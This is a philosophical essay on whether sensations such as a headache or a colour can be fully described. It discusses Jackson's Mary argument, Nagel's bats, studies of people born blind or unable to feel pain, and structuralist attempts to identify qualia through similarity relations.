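Raffman's argument is about what people can report by listening or looking without instruments. A violinist with an electronic tuner can give a pitch precisely. The woman has only her memory of last month's headache, so a limit on memory fits her difficulty best of the explanations so far. That limit does not explain why words would fail to convey the headache to a friend who had never been in pain. Raffman accepts that knowing a piece of music requires having heard something at some point, so language cannot fully communicate that knowledge, but she treats this as a separate and less interesting kind of ineffability.

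Her nuances do pose a problem for a theory Dennett had defended earlier, that being conscious of something consists of having a series of intentions to say things. If listeners consciously hear differences they cannot report, consciousness includes more than those intentions.

### What the words leave over

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) argue in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* that sensations seem impossible to describe both because they are too rich for words and because people have an unusually strong drive to make themselves understood. The "meta-problem" is what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the problem of explaining why people find consciousness so puzzling. People keep inventing words, metaphors and pictures to convey their experiences, whereas chimpanzees can notice that they are uncertain but don't invent signals to tell one another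 what it is like. Since each word has to cover a vast range of experiences, words always fail to predict or compress some of what a person feels. People go on attending to this residue because they still want to share it, and they call it ineffable.

To show how little information language can carry, they compare silent reading, which takes in about 190 bits a second, with the optic nerve, which the vision scientist David Marr estimated to transmit about 10 million. The difference is a factor of more than 50,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude, not the two they report. But the ratio is a poor measure of ineffability, because much of the traffic in the optic nerve may never reach awareness, and a slow channel can carry a long message if it has enough time. At 190 bits a second, a reader would need about fifteen hours to take in one second of optic-nerve signals. This explains well why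 nobody fully describes a sensation in conversation, but it doesn't show that a full description is impossible.

On their account, the size of the residue depends on the vocabulary. A new term for a variety of red makes it smaller, though they hold that no number of new terms would remove it. Even if they are right, the residue may matter very little, because it could shrink until it contained only differences that nobody would ever notice.

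They disagree with Dennett on one important point. They think that experiencing pink requires judging that something is pink, but also includes more than that judgement, such as the way the pink stands out against a green background.

### The defenders' reply

Someone who believes in ineffable qualia can accept almost all of this. Limits on memory and vocabulary may well explain why people call their sensations ineffable, but people might also call them that because the sensations really are ineffable. De Léon observes that Dennett's account of hearing the osprey is not a direct argument against ineffable qualities, and would strengthen Dennett's case only if there were good evidence that the account was true. Fernando and colleagues say much the same of their own theory. Explaining why people insist on a gap between experience and any physical description neither proves nor disproves that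 the gap exists.

The reply is correct. But suppose people would call their sensations ineffable whether or not those sensations had an indescribable quality, simply because they forget fine shades and run out of words. Then their saying so is not evidence of such a quality, and the defender needs other evidence.

De Léon agrees that people can learn to find more structure in a taste or a chord, but he thinks the experience changes as they learn. This is a problem for Dennett's guitar example, because Dennett himself says that the third pluck gives a strikingly different experience from the first. A listener who now reports two notes may describe the third experience perfectly without describing the single, guitarish sound she first heard. Dennett can answer that her ears were responding to the same overtones all along. That is true of the sound that reached her, but the defender was asking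 how it seemed to her at the time.

De Léon also doubts that describing the relations between sensations would describe the sensations themselves. He says it would not be enough for a blind person to learn that red is a warm colour which seems to advance towards the viewer and contains no trace of other colours. Yet he ends by suggesting that ineffability may have more to do with language than with qualia. Speakers cannot compare their sensations directly to agree on words for them, which was part of the problem with Wittgenstein's beetle. Every description is also less than the thing it describes, and De Léon asks why descriptions of sensations should be any different. A description of a pineapple does not supply a pineapple, but nobody concludes that pineapples are ineffable. Anyone who treats sensations as a special case has to show that a listener who gets only the description lacks some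 knowledge, and not merely a sensation.

### What practice can do

These explanations lead to different expectations about training. If some sensations are simple, people can learn names for them but never definitions. A perfumer could teach an apprentice the name of a smell by letting him sniff it, but could not explain the smell to someone born without a sense of smell. If sensations are hard to describe because they are rich, people should find more to say as they learn to distinguish their parts. Dennett expects this of wine tasters as well as musicians. Wines that once tasted the same come to taste different, and a flavour that seemed simple turns out to be a compound. Raffman's theory allows for both sharper hearing and a larger vocabulary, but it implies that people will still hear more differences than they can name.

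The evidence from music supports her, at least for intervals. In the studies she reviews, enough practice in undemanding conditions can entirely remove the tendency to hear every example of an interval as the same. But the trained listeners in these experiments still identified intervals only to the nearest semitone, so years of training had not given them names for all the differences they could hear.

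Dennett offers no measurements of how training changes a wine taster's palate, and he cites Adrienne Lehrer's study of wine talk, *Wine and Conversation* (1983), as grounds for scepticism about the powers of human tasters. An expert's fluency is therefore weak evidence that practice has made a taste describable. Calling a wine velvety describes it only if another taster can use the word to pick that wine out from others. In a proper test, experts and beginners would write descriptions for partners to match with the glasses, and a separate check would show which wines each group could tell apart. If the experts did better only at telling the wines apart, their palates would have improved but not their descriptions.

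The woman would find it harder to practise than a musician or a taster would. A guitarist can pluck the string again while her teacher listens to the same note and corrects her, and a taster can take another sip from the same bottle. The woman can't have Tuesday's headache again, and no teacher can feel it. At best, she could check her words against something she can record, such as which of the headaches she calls dull go away when she takes a particular drug.

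## Whether a full description tells the listener what a sensation is like

Suppose the woman with the headache had no limits of vocabulary or memory and gave a complete description to a friend who has never felt pain. If de Léon's comparison with pineapples is right, the friend would lack only the headache itself. Many philosophers think the friend would also lack some knowledge. They usually argue this with examples of bats and colours, but their arguments apply to headaches too.

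Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, chose an animal that most people believe has experiences, but that perceives much of the world by sonar. A zoologist can find out how a bat uses the echoes of its cries to judge an insect's distance and movement, but that doesn't tell the zoologist how the insect seems to the bat. Imagining that one has webbed arms and hangs upside down in an attic all day doesn't help, because it shows only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat.

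Nagel thought one person can often say correctly what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough, because a "point of view" in his sense is a type that many individuals can share. He therefore didn't think the obstacle was that experiences are private. The woman's doctor, who has had headaches, can say what her experience is like much better than the friend can. Nagel thought nobody yet understood how physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false.

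### Mary and the tomato

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, did conclude that physicalism is false. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. She even knows how light from the sky, acting on someone's retina, leads to the movements of the vocal cords and lungs that produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees a red tomato. Jackson thought it "just obvious" that she would learn something. His argument can be set out in four steps:

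1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about human colour vision.
2. When she first sees something red, she learns a fact about human colour vision that she did not know before, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So at least one fact about human colour vision is not a physical fact.
4. So physicalism is false.

Philosophers have since published more than a thousand papers on Mary, according to Sobrado's *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (2025). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* separates two claims. The first is that nobody could deduce certain truths about consciousness from the complete physical truth. The second is that the physical truth therefore does not determine them. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, someone may know where Samuel Clemens was born and be unable to deduce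 where Mark Twain was born, although they were the same man. The second claim bears on whether headaches are physical, but the friend wants to know whether reading the description would tell her what this one is like, and only the first claim bears on that.

Jackson also limited Mary to physical information, whereas the woman can use comparisons, metaphors and anything else that words can express. The philosopher David Lewis argued that adding non-physical information to Mary's library would make no difference. If there were a science of non-physical facts about experience, Mary could study it through her monitor, and she would apparently still learn something from seeing the tomato. Her difficulty seems to be with lessons of any kind, not just physics lessons. Lewis's point makes the example more worrying for anyone who hopes to convey a headache in words, but less worrying for physicalists,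 because a complete non-physical theory would apparently not tell Mary what seeing red is like either.

### What Mary gains

Jackson, in his early work, and David Chalmers say that Mary learns a new fact. In the same paper, Jackson also described Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. Jackson thought scientists would not know what the extra colour was like, however much they learned about Fred's brain. If he was right, a physical description of the headache would always leave out a fact. The woman could try to add it by saying "and it feels like *this*", but only a listener who had felt something similar would know what she meant, so her description might convey the headache to another sufferer but not to the friend.

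Laurence Nemirow, and later Lewis, held that Mary gains abilities instead of information. She can now recognise red, remember it and imagine it at will. Similarly, when reading a book about cycling doesn't teach someone to ride, people don't conclude that the book left out a fact. On this view, the woman's description could be complete, but the friend would still need to have a headache to gain the abilities. Lewis allowed that extremely precise brain surgery could also produce them.

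This account has trouble with fine detail. Like Tye's viewer with red-17, the woman seems to know exactly how her throb feels on Tuesday, even if by Thursday she can neither imagine it accurately nor recognise it. In Earl Conee's example, Martha can visualise any shade midway between two shades she has seen. She hears that cherry red is midway between burgundy red and fire red, but has not yet tried to visualise it. She therefore has the ability to imagine cherry red without yet knowing what it is like to see it.

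Conee concluded that Mary gains acquaintance with red, which is neither a fact nor an ability. People can know a great deal about a city, but they have to go there to know the city itself. Similarly, they have to have an experience and notice its quality to know that quality. If Conee is right, de Léon's comparison with the pineapple is nearly correct, because the friend has all the facts and lacks only something that descriptions were never meant to supply. But acquaintance is neither true nor false, while Mary's thought on seeing the tomato, "so this is what red is like", seems to answer a question and could be wrong. If someone had painted the tomato blue and told her that it was red, she would have left the room with a false belief about what seeing red is like.

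Brian Loar's account explains that mistake. He thought Mary already knew every fact about seeing red, including the one she seems to discover, but only in scientific terms. Seeing the tomato gives her a new concept of the same experience, which she applies by recognising it. She can then form new beliefs, true or false, about a fact she already knew, much as someone can learn that Mark Twain was born in Missouri after years of knowing it about Samuel Clemens. Chalmers objects to using this account to defend physicalism. He argues that physicalists can explain in physical terms how people get such a concept, or use the concept to explain why Mary's discovery seems so striking, but cannot do both. Loar's account implies that a description may give the friend every fact about the headache and still not let her think of it as the woman does, because she can form that concept only by having the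 feeling.

Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. In his version of the story, her captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She notices the trick at once because she knows exactly what effects blue and yellow would have on her nervous system and her thoughts, and can tell which effects she is having. Dennett thinks readers find Jackson's conclusion obvious because they imagine someone who knows a great deal, not someone who knows everything physical. But his story doesn't show that she would learn nothing. She may be using her own reactions to identify the colour, which she could do without having known in advance what it would look like.

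To meet this objection, Dennett imagined RoboMary, a robot with black-and-white cameras. She studies otherwise identical robots that have colour cameras, then writes software that adds to her own images the colours theirs would have. Some readers would call this cheating because she has simply given herself colour vision, so Dennett added a version in which she cannot alter her colour system. Instead, she builds a model of herself without that restriction, works out what state a ripe tomato would put the model in, and puts herself in that state. When she gets colour cameras, nothing about seeing colour surprises her.

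RoboMary learns what red is like by using the description to change her own state to match the one described. Reading it would not have been enough. A friend with the same power over her own brain could use the woman's description to put herself in the state that a headache would leave her in, and she would then know what it was like. Human readers cannot do this, so Dennett's example gives little reason to expect that a complete description would teach them what a headache is like. It does suggest, however, that they may fail to learn this even when the description leaves nothing out.

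Jackson eventually gave up the argument. In his *Postscript on Qualia* he writes that anyone who knew enough about the physical nature of our world could in principle deduce "the redness of our reds", even though it strongly appears that nobody could. He compares this with deducing how things move from a list of where everything is at each moment. That deduction works if motion in our world is nothing more than being in different places at different times.

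He changed his mind largely because of what his earlier view implied about causes. In 1982 he held that qualia are epiphenomenal, meaning that the brain produces them but they have no physical effects. The quale of red would then play no part in causing Mary's gasp at the tomato or her later memory of it. Likewise, if the feel of the headache had no effects, it could not be why the woman calls this throb duller than last month's, and her words would be poor evidence of how it felt.

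### Nagel's objective phenomenology

Nagel ended his paper more hopefully, suggesting that people might develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that would make sense, at least in part, to beings who could not have them. One of its aims might be to explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He thought comparisons like the one Locke's blind man made between scarlet and the sound of a trumpet would seem unhelpful to anyone who had both seen red and heard a trumpet. He expected more from describing the structure of perception, though he thought the explanation would eventually reach a limit.

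Andrew Lee, in *Objective Phenomenology*, develops the proposal. He defines a point of view as a set of capacities for having experiences, and calls a fact objective if a being could understand it from any point of view at all. Most facts about what experiences are like fail this test, because understanding them requires the right concepts, and Lee finds only four plausible ways to get those concepts:

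- introspection, or attending to one's own experience
- abstraction, or picking out what several experiences have in common
- extrapolation along a dimension one already knows, as when someone imagines a missing shade of blue
- recombination, as when someone who has seen red and heard a trumpet imagines both at once

Each of these starts from experiences a person has had, so none will give a human the concept of a radically different experience.

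Lee argues that structure is an exception, because a description can convey it. Part of what it is like to see colours is that they vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and a mathematical model can represent how similar each colour is to every other. Someone could keep only the model's shape and remove everything about how the colours look. If scientists learned that the same shape fits a bat's echolocation experiences, they would know something about what those experiences are like. If they learned that an alien's experiences needed a seven-dimensional model, they would know that those experiences vary in more ways than human colour experiences do. To understand such facts, a being needs only the general concept of an experience, which any conscious being can acquire, and concepts such as number, part and magnitude, which also occur in mathematics and physics.

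An alien who had never felt pain could therefore learn that one of the woman's experiences pulsed at a steady rate and doubled in strength within an hour. But the same description could fit the experience of hearing a drum get louder. Lee accepts that structural facts never fully characterise an experience, but replies that a list of its qualities wouldn't either, unless it included their structure. That is true, but the friend has the structure and still lacks the qualities.

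Lee also points out that few listeners are as limited as his alien. As with Locke's rainbow, someone who has had other pains may be able to work out roughly what a throbbing headache is like. Mary's problem arises only for someone who lacks a whole kind of experience. A listener could still find it hard to learn which structural facts are true. Lee argues that one could know everything physical about a creature, and know that it is conscious, without being able to deduce how many dimensions its experience has.

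### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth can learn how colours are related only from other people, so studying them tests how much of this structure words can convey. For *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Cooper had volunteers rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. A statistical program placed the names on a map so that similar colours lay close together. For people with any colour vision, the names formed Newton's colour circle, which runs through the colours of the spectrum and joins violet to red. The results for all the totally blind volunteers fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision. In an early account of the work, the judgements of six blind adults produced little more than a cluster of warm colours and a cluster of cool ones.

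In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Marmor (1978) got a better result from a larger group. She gave the same nine names to 16 students blind from birth, 16 who had lost their sight later, usually in adolescence, and 16 with normal sight. All three groups produced the colour circle, and those blind from birth differed from the sighted mainly by swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. A few of them remembered learning about the spectrum in science classes. They said they had mostly learned about colours from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, or about how to dress to please sighted people.

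Marmor was generous in describing the early-blind students' knowledge as almost as precise as that of the sighted. A two-dimensional map accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted group's judgements but only 44 per cent in the early-blind group's. The early-blind students also differed much more from one another. The map accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in one student's judgements, about as much as for the sighted group, but only 8 per cent in another's. The lowest figure for a sighted student was 66 per cent. Some early-blind people evidently learn the colour circle from ordinary talk, while others learn very little of it. None of these students had anything like Mary's education, so we can't infer from their failures what a full description could do.

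Knowing the circle is different from knowing what the colours look like. Marmor observed that if these students regained their sight, they would not be able to point to the things their colour words named. Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind volunteers knew that red and green are very different but could not see the difference. When they ranked colour names, they produced the normal circle, but when they ranked the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green.

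One of Shepard and Cooper's volunteers was closer to Mary. A rod monochromat, whose retina works without the cells that distinguish colours, this person saw only light and dark, yet ranked the colour names roughly as people with normal sight did. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist with the same condition, knew the physics of colour and the physiology of colour vision thoroughly, and he wrote that none of it helped him to understand what colours really were. His testimony supports Jackson's intuition but is not decisive, because he never saw colour and so could not find out whether he had been right.

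Blind people can also work out new facts about colours without knowing how they look. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Both groups gave more colours to a fairy-tale book than to an instruction manual. On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's. A language model trained only on text managed about 0.5. Sighted people often mentioned books they owned, whereas a blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. This is a good inference, but it relies on what colours are for, so someone who thought of colour as an invisible label could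 make it equally well.

Brain scans also suggest that the knowledge people born blind have of color is abstract. Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the word "red" activated the same areas of their brains as "justice", but he cautioned that the findings were far from definitive.

### People born without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel pain from injuries. They hear others talk about pain all their lives, much as blind people hear about colours. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested how well such people judge pain in others. According to the blog post *Misery and Empathy* by Neurocritic (2006), the twelve patients did not flinch at prolonged pinpricks or a temperature of 50 degrees. They and a larger control group read descriptions of events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller,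 and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt someone else. The two groups' ratings didn't differ, and the patients were about as likely as the controls to see pain in people's faces.

The two groups differed when they watched videos of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from a bar, that showed no faces and contained no cries of pain. The patients gave lower ratings, and their ratings varied more. Patients who scored higher for empathy saw more pain, but this was not true of the controls. A person can learn from conversation that dentists' drills hurt, but may never have heard anyone rate that particular fall. Someone who has felt pain can perhaps imagine the landing. In a later brain-imaging study, summarised by the British Psychological Society, the patients with higher empathy scores also showed more activity in regions that people use to take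 another's perspective. They may have been working out how the victim felt from what they knew about people. All these tests concern how much something hurts, so a patient could score perfectly without knowing the difference between a throb and a sting.

A few of these patients eventually feel pain. *Tension-type headache as the unique pain experience of a patient*, a 2005 case report, describes a 32-year-old woman who had broken bones, undergone dental drilling without anaesthetic and given birth twice, all without pain. Three weeks after her younger brother died in a car accident, she felt an enormous weight on top of her head, which hurt so much that she could not concentrate on her work. The pain faded after a few days and was gone within two weeks. Her description met the criteria for a tension-type headache, and her doctor had recorded the episode at the time.

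Hardy worried that such a person might not recognise a first pain. This woman apparently did, but the case report cautions that patients with the condition sometimes copy other people's pain language to avoid seeming strange, and that she might have reinterpreted her grief afterwards as physical. She was also not quite in Mary's position, since she had felt tickles and intense itching. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain* similarly notes that people with several forms of the condition can taste the heat of spicy food and feel emotional pain, so they have some experiences from which to extrapolate.

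Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe a 37-year-old woman who painlessly fractured her pelvis, apparently during labour. Some months later she reported buzzing and electric shocks in her legs and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis. She later described headaches, aching and "the sting of a graze". Wheeler and colleagues concede that such words are of limited value from someone who had never felt pain before. They give more weight to her seeking help at a pain clinic. Her behaviour is good evidence that the sensations were unpleasant, but it can't show that her "sting" feels like anyone else's.

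Neither woman could say in advance what her pain would be like, because neither knew it was coming. Researchers could arrange a fairer test. *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice* describes a patient who detected none of the brief laser heat pulses applied to the skin. During an infusion of naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, the patient detected 80 per cent of them. Before giving the drug, researchers could let such a volunteer study detailed descriptions of two different pains, then ask which was which as soon as the volunteer felt them. A correct answer would show that a description can pick out a sensation for someone who has never had it. Someone who holds Jackson's 1982 view could still reply that the volunteer didn't know what either pain was like until the laser came on.

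## Whether its relations to other sensations identify a sensation

Lee's alien, given only the structure of the woman's headache, could not tell it from a drum getting louder. Moritz Schlick, who founded the Vienna Circle of philosophers, thought that all communication had this limit. In his 1932 London lectures, *Form and Content*, he argued that language can express the structure of experience but never its content. When the woman calls her headache duller than last month's, the doctor learns how it compares with her other pains but has to imagine how each one feels. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, quotes a later statement of the idea by David Chalmers, who says that people can easily discuss how experiences are related, even if the experiences themselves are in some sense ineffable.

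A listener may learn more from structure than Schlick's contrast suggests, because sometimes only one thing has a particular set of relations. Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, imagined a railway map without station names. A reader could still work out which station was which by counting the lines that meet at each station, and then at its neighbours, unless two stations had exactly the same connections throughout the network. If each of a person's sensations has a unique set of relations to the others, the woman could identify her headache by describing those relations, without expressing its content.

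### Colours that could change places

Locke supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and the reverse. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and neither could discover the difference, because one man's mind can't pass into another man's body to look. Locke thought such differences unlikely. Some philosophers have since imagined making the comparison through a cable between two brains. Philosophers now call this kind of swap an inverted spectrum, and usually choose other colours. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, describes a tomato that looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to another.

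The two men will go on agreeing only if the swap leaves every similarity between colours unchanged. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer worked out which swaps could do that. Colours arranged by similarity form a lopsided solid. The most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid violet. This undermines Locke's own example, because a man to whom marigolds looked the way violets look to everyone else would say that marigolds were the darker flower. The swap would go undetected only if light and dark had also changed places, so that snow looked to him the way coal looks to others.

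Palmer concluded that people would notice a reversal of the rainbow, but that three other changes might go undetected. One exchanges only red with green. Another exchanges blue with yellow and black with white, and the last exchanges all three pairs. Whether even these would go unnoticed depends on how people group colours. Exchanging red and green turns orange into a yellowish green. English speakers treat orange as a colour in its own right and have a common name for it, but they don't do this for yellowish green. If that reflects how the colours look, somebody with red and green exchanged would group them differently, and others could detect the difference. If it is only a habit of English, he would learn the same groups as everyone else, and the exchange could go unnoticed.

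Palmer thought that behaviour can reveal only the relations among a person's colour experiences, however many asymmetries psychologists find. He called this limit the isomorphism constraint. Two sets of experiences are isomorphic if some one-to-one pairing of their members preserves all the relations.

### Three pains

A small example shows how relations can identify a sensation and how they can fail to. Suppose the woman knows only three pains, a throb, an ache and a sting, and rates how different each pair is. She puts the throb and the ache 2 apart, the ache and the sting 3 apart, and the throb and the sting 4 apart. A second patient rates three pains of his own, which he calls *x*, *y* and *z*. He puts *x* and *y* 2 apart, *y* and *z* 3 apart, and *x* and *z* 4 apart.

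Only one of the six ways of pairing her pains with his keeps all the distances, and finding it doesn't require either patient to know the other's words. Her throb is 2 from one of her other pains and 4 from the other. *x* is the only one of his pains with those distances, so her throb goes with *x*. By the same reasoning, her ache goes with *y* and her sting with *z*.

Now suppose that each patient's ratings are 2, 3 and 3. The woman's throb and ache are still 2 apart, but the sting is 3 from both. Anyone can identify the sting, because it is the only pain equally far from the other two. Swapping the throb and the ache changes none of the ratings, so a listener who knows only the distances can't tell which of the two she has. If all three distances were 3, all six pairings would fit the ratings, and the listener couldn't identify any of the pains.

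Adding a sensation in the right place would help, but asking for the same ratings again would not, as the title of *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) implies. If the woman also knows an itch that is 4 from the throb, 5 from the ache and 6 from the sting, the throb and the ache are no longer interchangeable. The paper treats this as a matter of experimental design, and reports that choosing the stimuli in advance cut disastrous mismatches from 75 per cent to 2 per cent in tests on 93 representations from computer models. But the researcher can add only sensations that people can have. If exchanging red and green preserved every relation in colour space, no extra colour would reveal the exchange.

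### Qualities that nobody can compare

Kleiner generalises this reasoning. He calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if no reasonable method can establish whether two people share it, and he uses "qualia" only for such aspects. He assumes that people can recognise a quale when it recurs, and so can label it. Wittgenstein's diarist could do no more than this, but Kleiner's subjects can also report relations between the experiences they have labelled, such as how similar they are, and he assumes that other people can understand those reports.

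If people reported no relations between their sensations, anyone could exchange the labels in any way without detection, and a listener would learn nothing from a label. If people do report relations, an exchange goes undetected only if it leaves all of them unchanged. Mathematicians call such an exchange an automorphism. The pains with distances 2, 3 and 4 have only the trivial automorphism, which leaves every label in place, while those with distances 2, 3 and 3 also have one that exchanges throb and ache.

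Two labels belong to the same class if some automorphism turns one into the other. According to Kleiner, these classes are what people can refer to across different minds. In the 2, 3, 3 case, throb and ache form one class, and sting is in a class by itself. When the woman says "throb", a listener who knows only the structure learns that she has one of two pains. If she says "throb, then ache", he also learns that her pain changed to the other member of the class, because no automorphism turns this into "throb, then throb". Similarly, if exchanging red and green were an automorphism of colour space, those two colours would share a class, but pure yellow, which the exchange doesn't move, would be in a class by itself.

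All this depends on people understanding one another's reports of relations, and Kleiner mentions that a referee doubted whether they strictly can. One patient's rating of 3 may mean a bigger difference than another's. A more serious limitation is that automorphisms rearrange a single set of qualities, so they measure how many ways the woman's own pains could be rearranged unnoticed, but not whether the second patient's pains come from a different set.

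### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this difficulty about the physical world. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that through science we can learn only the structure of the world outside the mind. Newman replied that we would then learn almost nothing from science. If someone writes 2, 3 and 4 on slips of paper and assigns one slip to each pair among three spoons, the spoons stand in a relation with the same structure as the woman's pains. Anyone can do this with any collection that has the right number of members. So if we know only that *some* relation among things has a given structure, we know only how many things there are.

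Kleiner argues in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* that the objection threatens any claim that experience has a certain mathematical structure, if the claim requires only that a suitable relation exist. The woman's ratings avoid this objection because she is reporting a specific relation, how similar her pains feel, and the doctor knows from his own experience what it is for two pains to feel similar. Russell answered Newman similarly, by saying that people are directly acquainted with certain relations in space and time.

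Kleiner tries to avoid relying on acquaintance by requiring every relation in the mathematics to have a counterpart in experience that persists through exactly the changes that preserve the relation. For example, two shades of red still seem equally similar if both become a little darker, but the felt similarity disappears if one turns blue. The spoons and slips fail this requirement because nothing in experience corresponds to the slips. But Kleiner admits that his test works badly for a structure whose only automorphism leaves every element in place, because adding relations to it doesn't change its automorphisms. This exception is awkward because those are the structures in which every sensation has its own place.

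Even if the relation is felt similarity, a milder form of the objection remains. Three smells could also feel 2, 3 and 4 apart. Only one way of matching the woman's pains with the smells would then preserve these distances, and it would pair her throb with a smell, even though a throb doesn't feel like a smell.

### The structuralist reply

Some structuralists hold that there is nothing more to a sensation than its relations. Kleiner distinguishes this from the more cautious view that structure is all anyone can *know* about phenomenal character. Schlick was close to both views. He spoke of content that language can't express, but he also thought it meaningless to ask whether two people's content was the same, because no observation could settle it.

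A structuralist can fairly object that the smell example leaves out most of the relations. Pains have locations in the body, blend with heat and pressure, and differ from all smells in ways that smells don't differ from one another. With those relations included, the throb no longer matches a smell. The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues appeal here to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory (the mathematics of objects and the maps between them). Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that the lemma implies that an object's relations to all other objects in its category characterise it completely, up to isomorphism.

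The lemma is less helpful when nobody has labelled the other objects. In the 2, 3, 3 case, the throb is the pain that is 2 from the ache and 3 from the sting, and the ache is the pain that is 2 from the throb and 3 from the sting. These descriptions differ only for someone who already knows which pain is which.

The woman can tell her throb from her ache, so they are two pains, but because the case is symmetrical, the structuralist has to say that there is no fact about which of them feels like the second patient's *x*. If red and green were interchangeable in their relations to other colours, there would likewise be no fact about whether a tomato looked to one person as grass looks to another. Anyone who finds it obvious that there is such a fact will reject structuralism. De Léon's blind reader, who knows every relation that red has to other colours, gives them a further reason to reject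 it. Similarity ratings can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same ratings.

### Matching colours without their names

Ratings can still show whether people's sensations have distinctive places. Most comparisons of two people's colour ratings begin by assuming that a red patch plays the same part in both people's experience. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, dropped this assumption and asked whether the distances alone would pair red with red. They used a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which works like this:

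1. Participants saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and rated how different they were on an eight-point scale. There were 93 colours and therefore 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 different pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people to make a group.
2. For each group, a program placed the 93 colours as points in a space of 20 dimensions, so that the distances between points fitted the ratings as well as possible. Call the distance between colours *i* and *j* in one group D(i,j), and the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the other group D′(k,l).
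3. The program then ignored the names of the colours. It treated each point in the first group as a small pile of sand, to be spread over the points of the second group so that every point there ended up with the same amount. G(i,k) is the amount that goes from *i* to *k*. Because a pile can be split, a colour can partly match several others.
4. The program looked for the way of moving the sand that gave the lowest total of (D(i,j) − D′(k,l))² × G(i,k) × G(j,l), summed over all choices of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. The total is low when colours that are far apart in one group go to colours that are equally far apart in the other.
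5. Finally, the researchers restored the names and counted how often a colour had sent the largest share of its sand to the same colour.

If each pile goes to a single point, the total in the fourth step is proportional to the sum of the squared differences between matched distances. For the three pains, with distances of 2, 3 and 4, this sum is 0 for the correct pairing. Exchanging the throb and the ache keeps the distance between them but twice matches a 3 with a 4, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The other four pairings give 2, 6, 6 and 8. With distances of 2, 3 and 3, two pairings give 0, so the sum does not distinguish them.

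The 93 colours can be paired in more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways, too many to try, so the program improves a rough solution step by step. It can get stuck on a solution that no small change would improve. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran it 200 times for each pair of groups, from random starting points and with different settings, and kept the solution with the lowest total.

The researchers had usable data from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind and whose online test results were consistent with that. Most of the colour-blind participants probably had trouble with red and green. For each kind of comparison, they drew 20 random pairs of groups. The table gives the average percentage of colours for which the same colour came first, or among the first three or five, in the other group.

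| Groups compared | First | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

When the program matched colours between two groups with typical vision, it got only about half exactly right, but the right colour was nearly always among the top five of 93. That is good evidence that no rearrangement of these colours preserves the distances as well as leaving them where they are. If swapping reds and greens had preserved the distances equally well, the program should have chosen the swap about half the time, and the right reds and greens would have been among the top five much less often.

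The comparison with colour-blind people shows why leaving out the names matters. For one pair of groups, the two tables of distances had a correlation of 0.66 when the researchers lined them up by colour name, which looks like fair agreement. Without the names, the program matched only 1.1 per cent of the colours correctly, the rate expected by chance. Kawakita and colleagues think the matching failed because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people, though the rest of the structure is similar. Poor data can't explain the failure, because colour-blind groups matched one another very well.

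A table of distances leaves out asymmetrical relations between sensations. The distance from red to pink is the same as the distance from pink to red, but *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* points to many experiments in which people's similarity judgments were asymmetrical, and to an experiment on whether the order in which colour patches appear affects the ratings. Such differences make it harder to model colours as points in space, but they could help tell sensations apart. Throb and ache would no longer be interchangeable if "the throb is like the ache" received a different rating from "the ache is like the throb".

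### What a match shows

The high matching rates are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem. To pool 128 people's ratings, the researchers had to assume that each colour patch plays the same part in the experience of everyone in the group. They had set out to avoid this assumption, but did so only between groups. Two large random samples from one population will also have similar averages even if the people in it differ a great deal. For example, the groups of colour-blind participants matched even though their members' colour blindness varied in severity.

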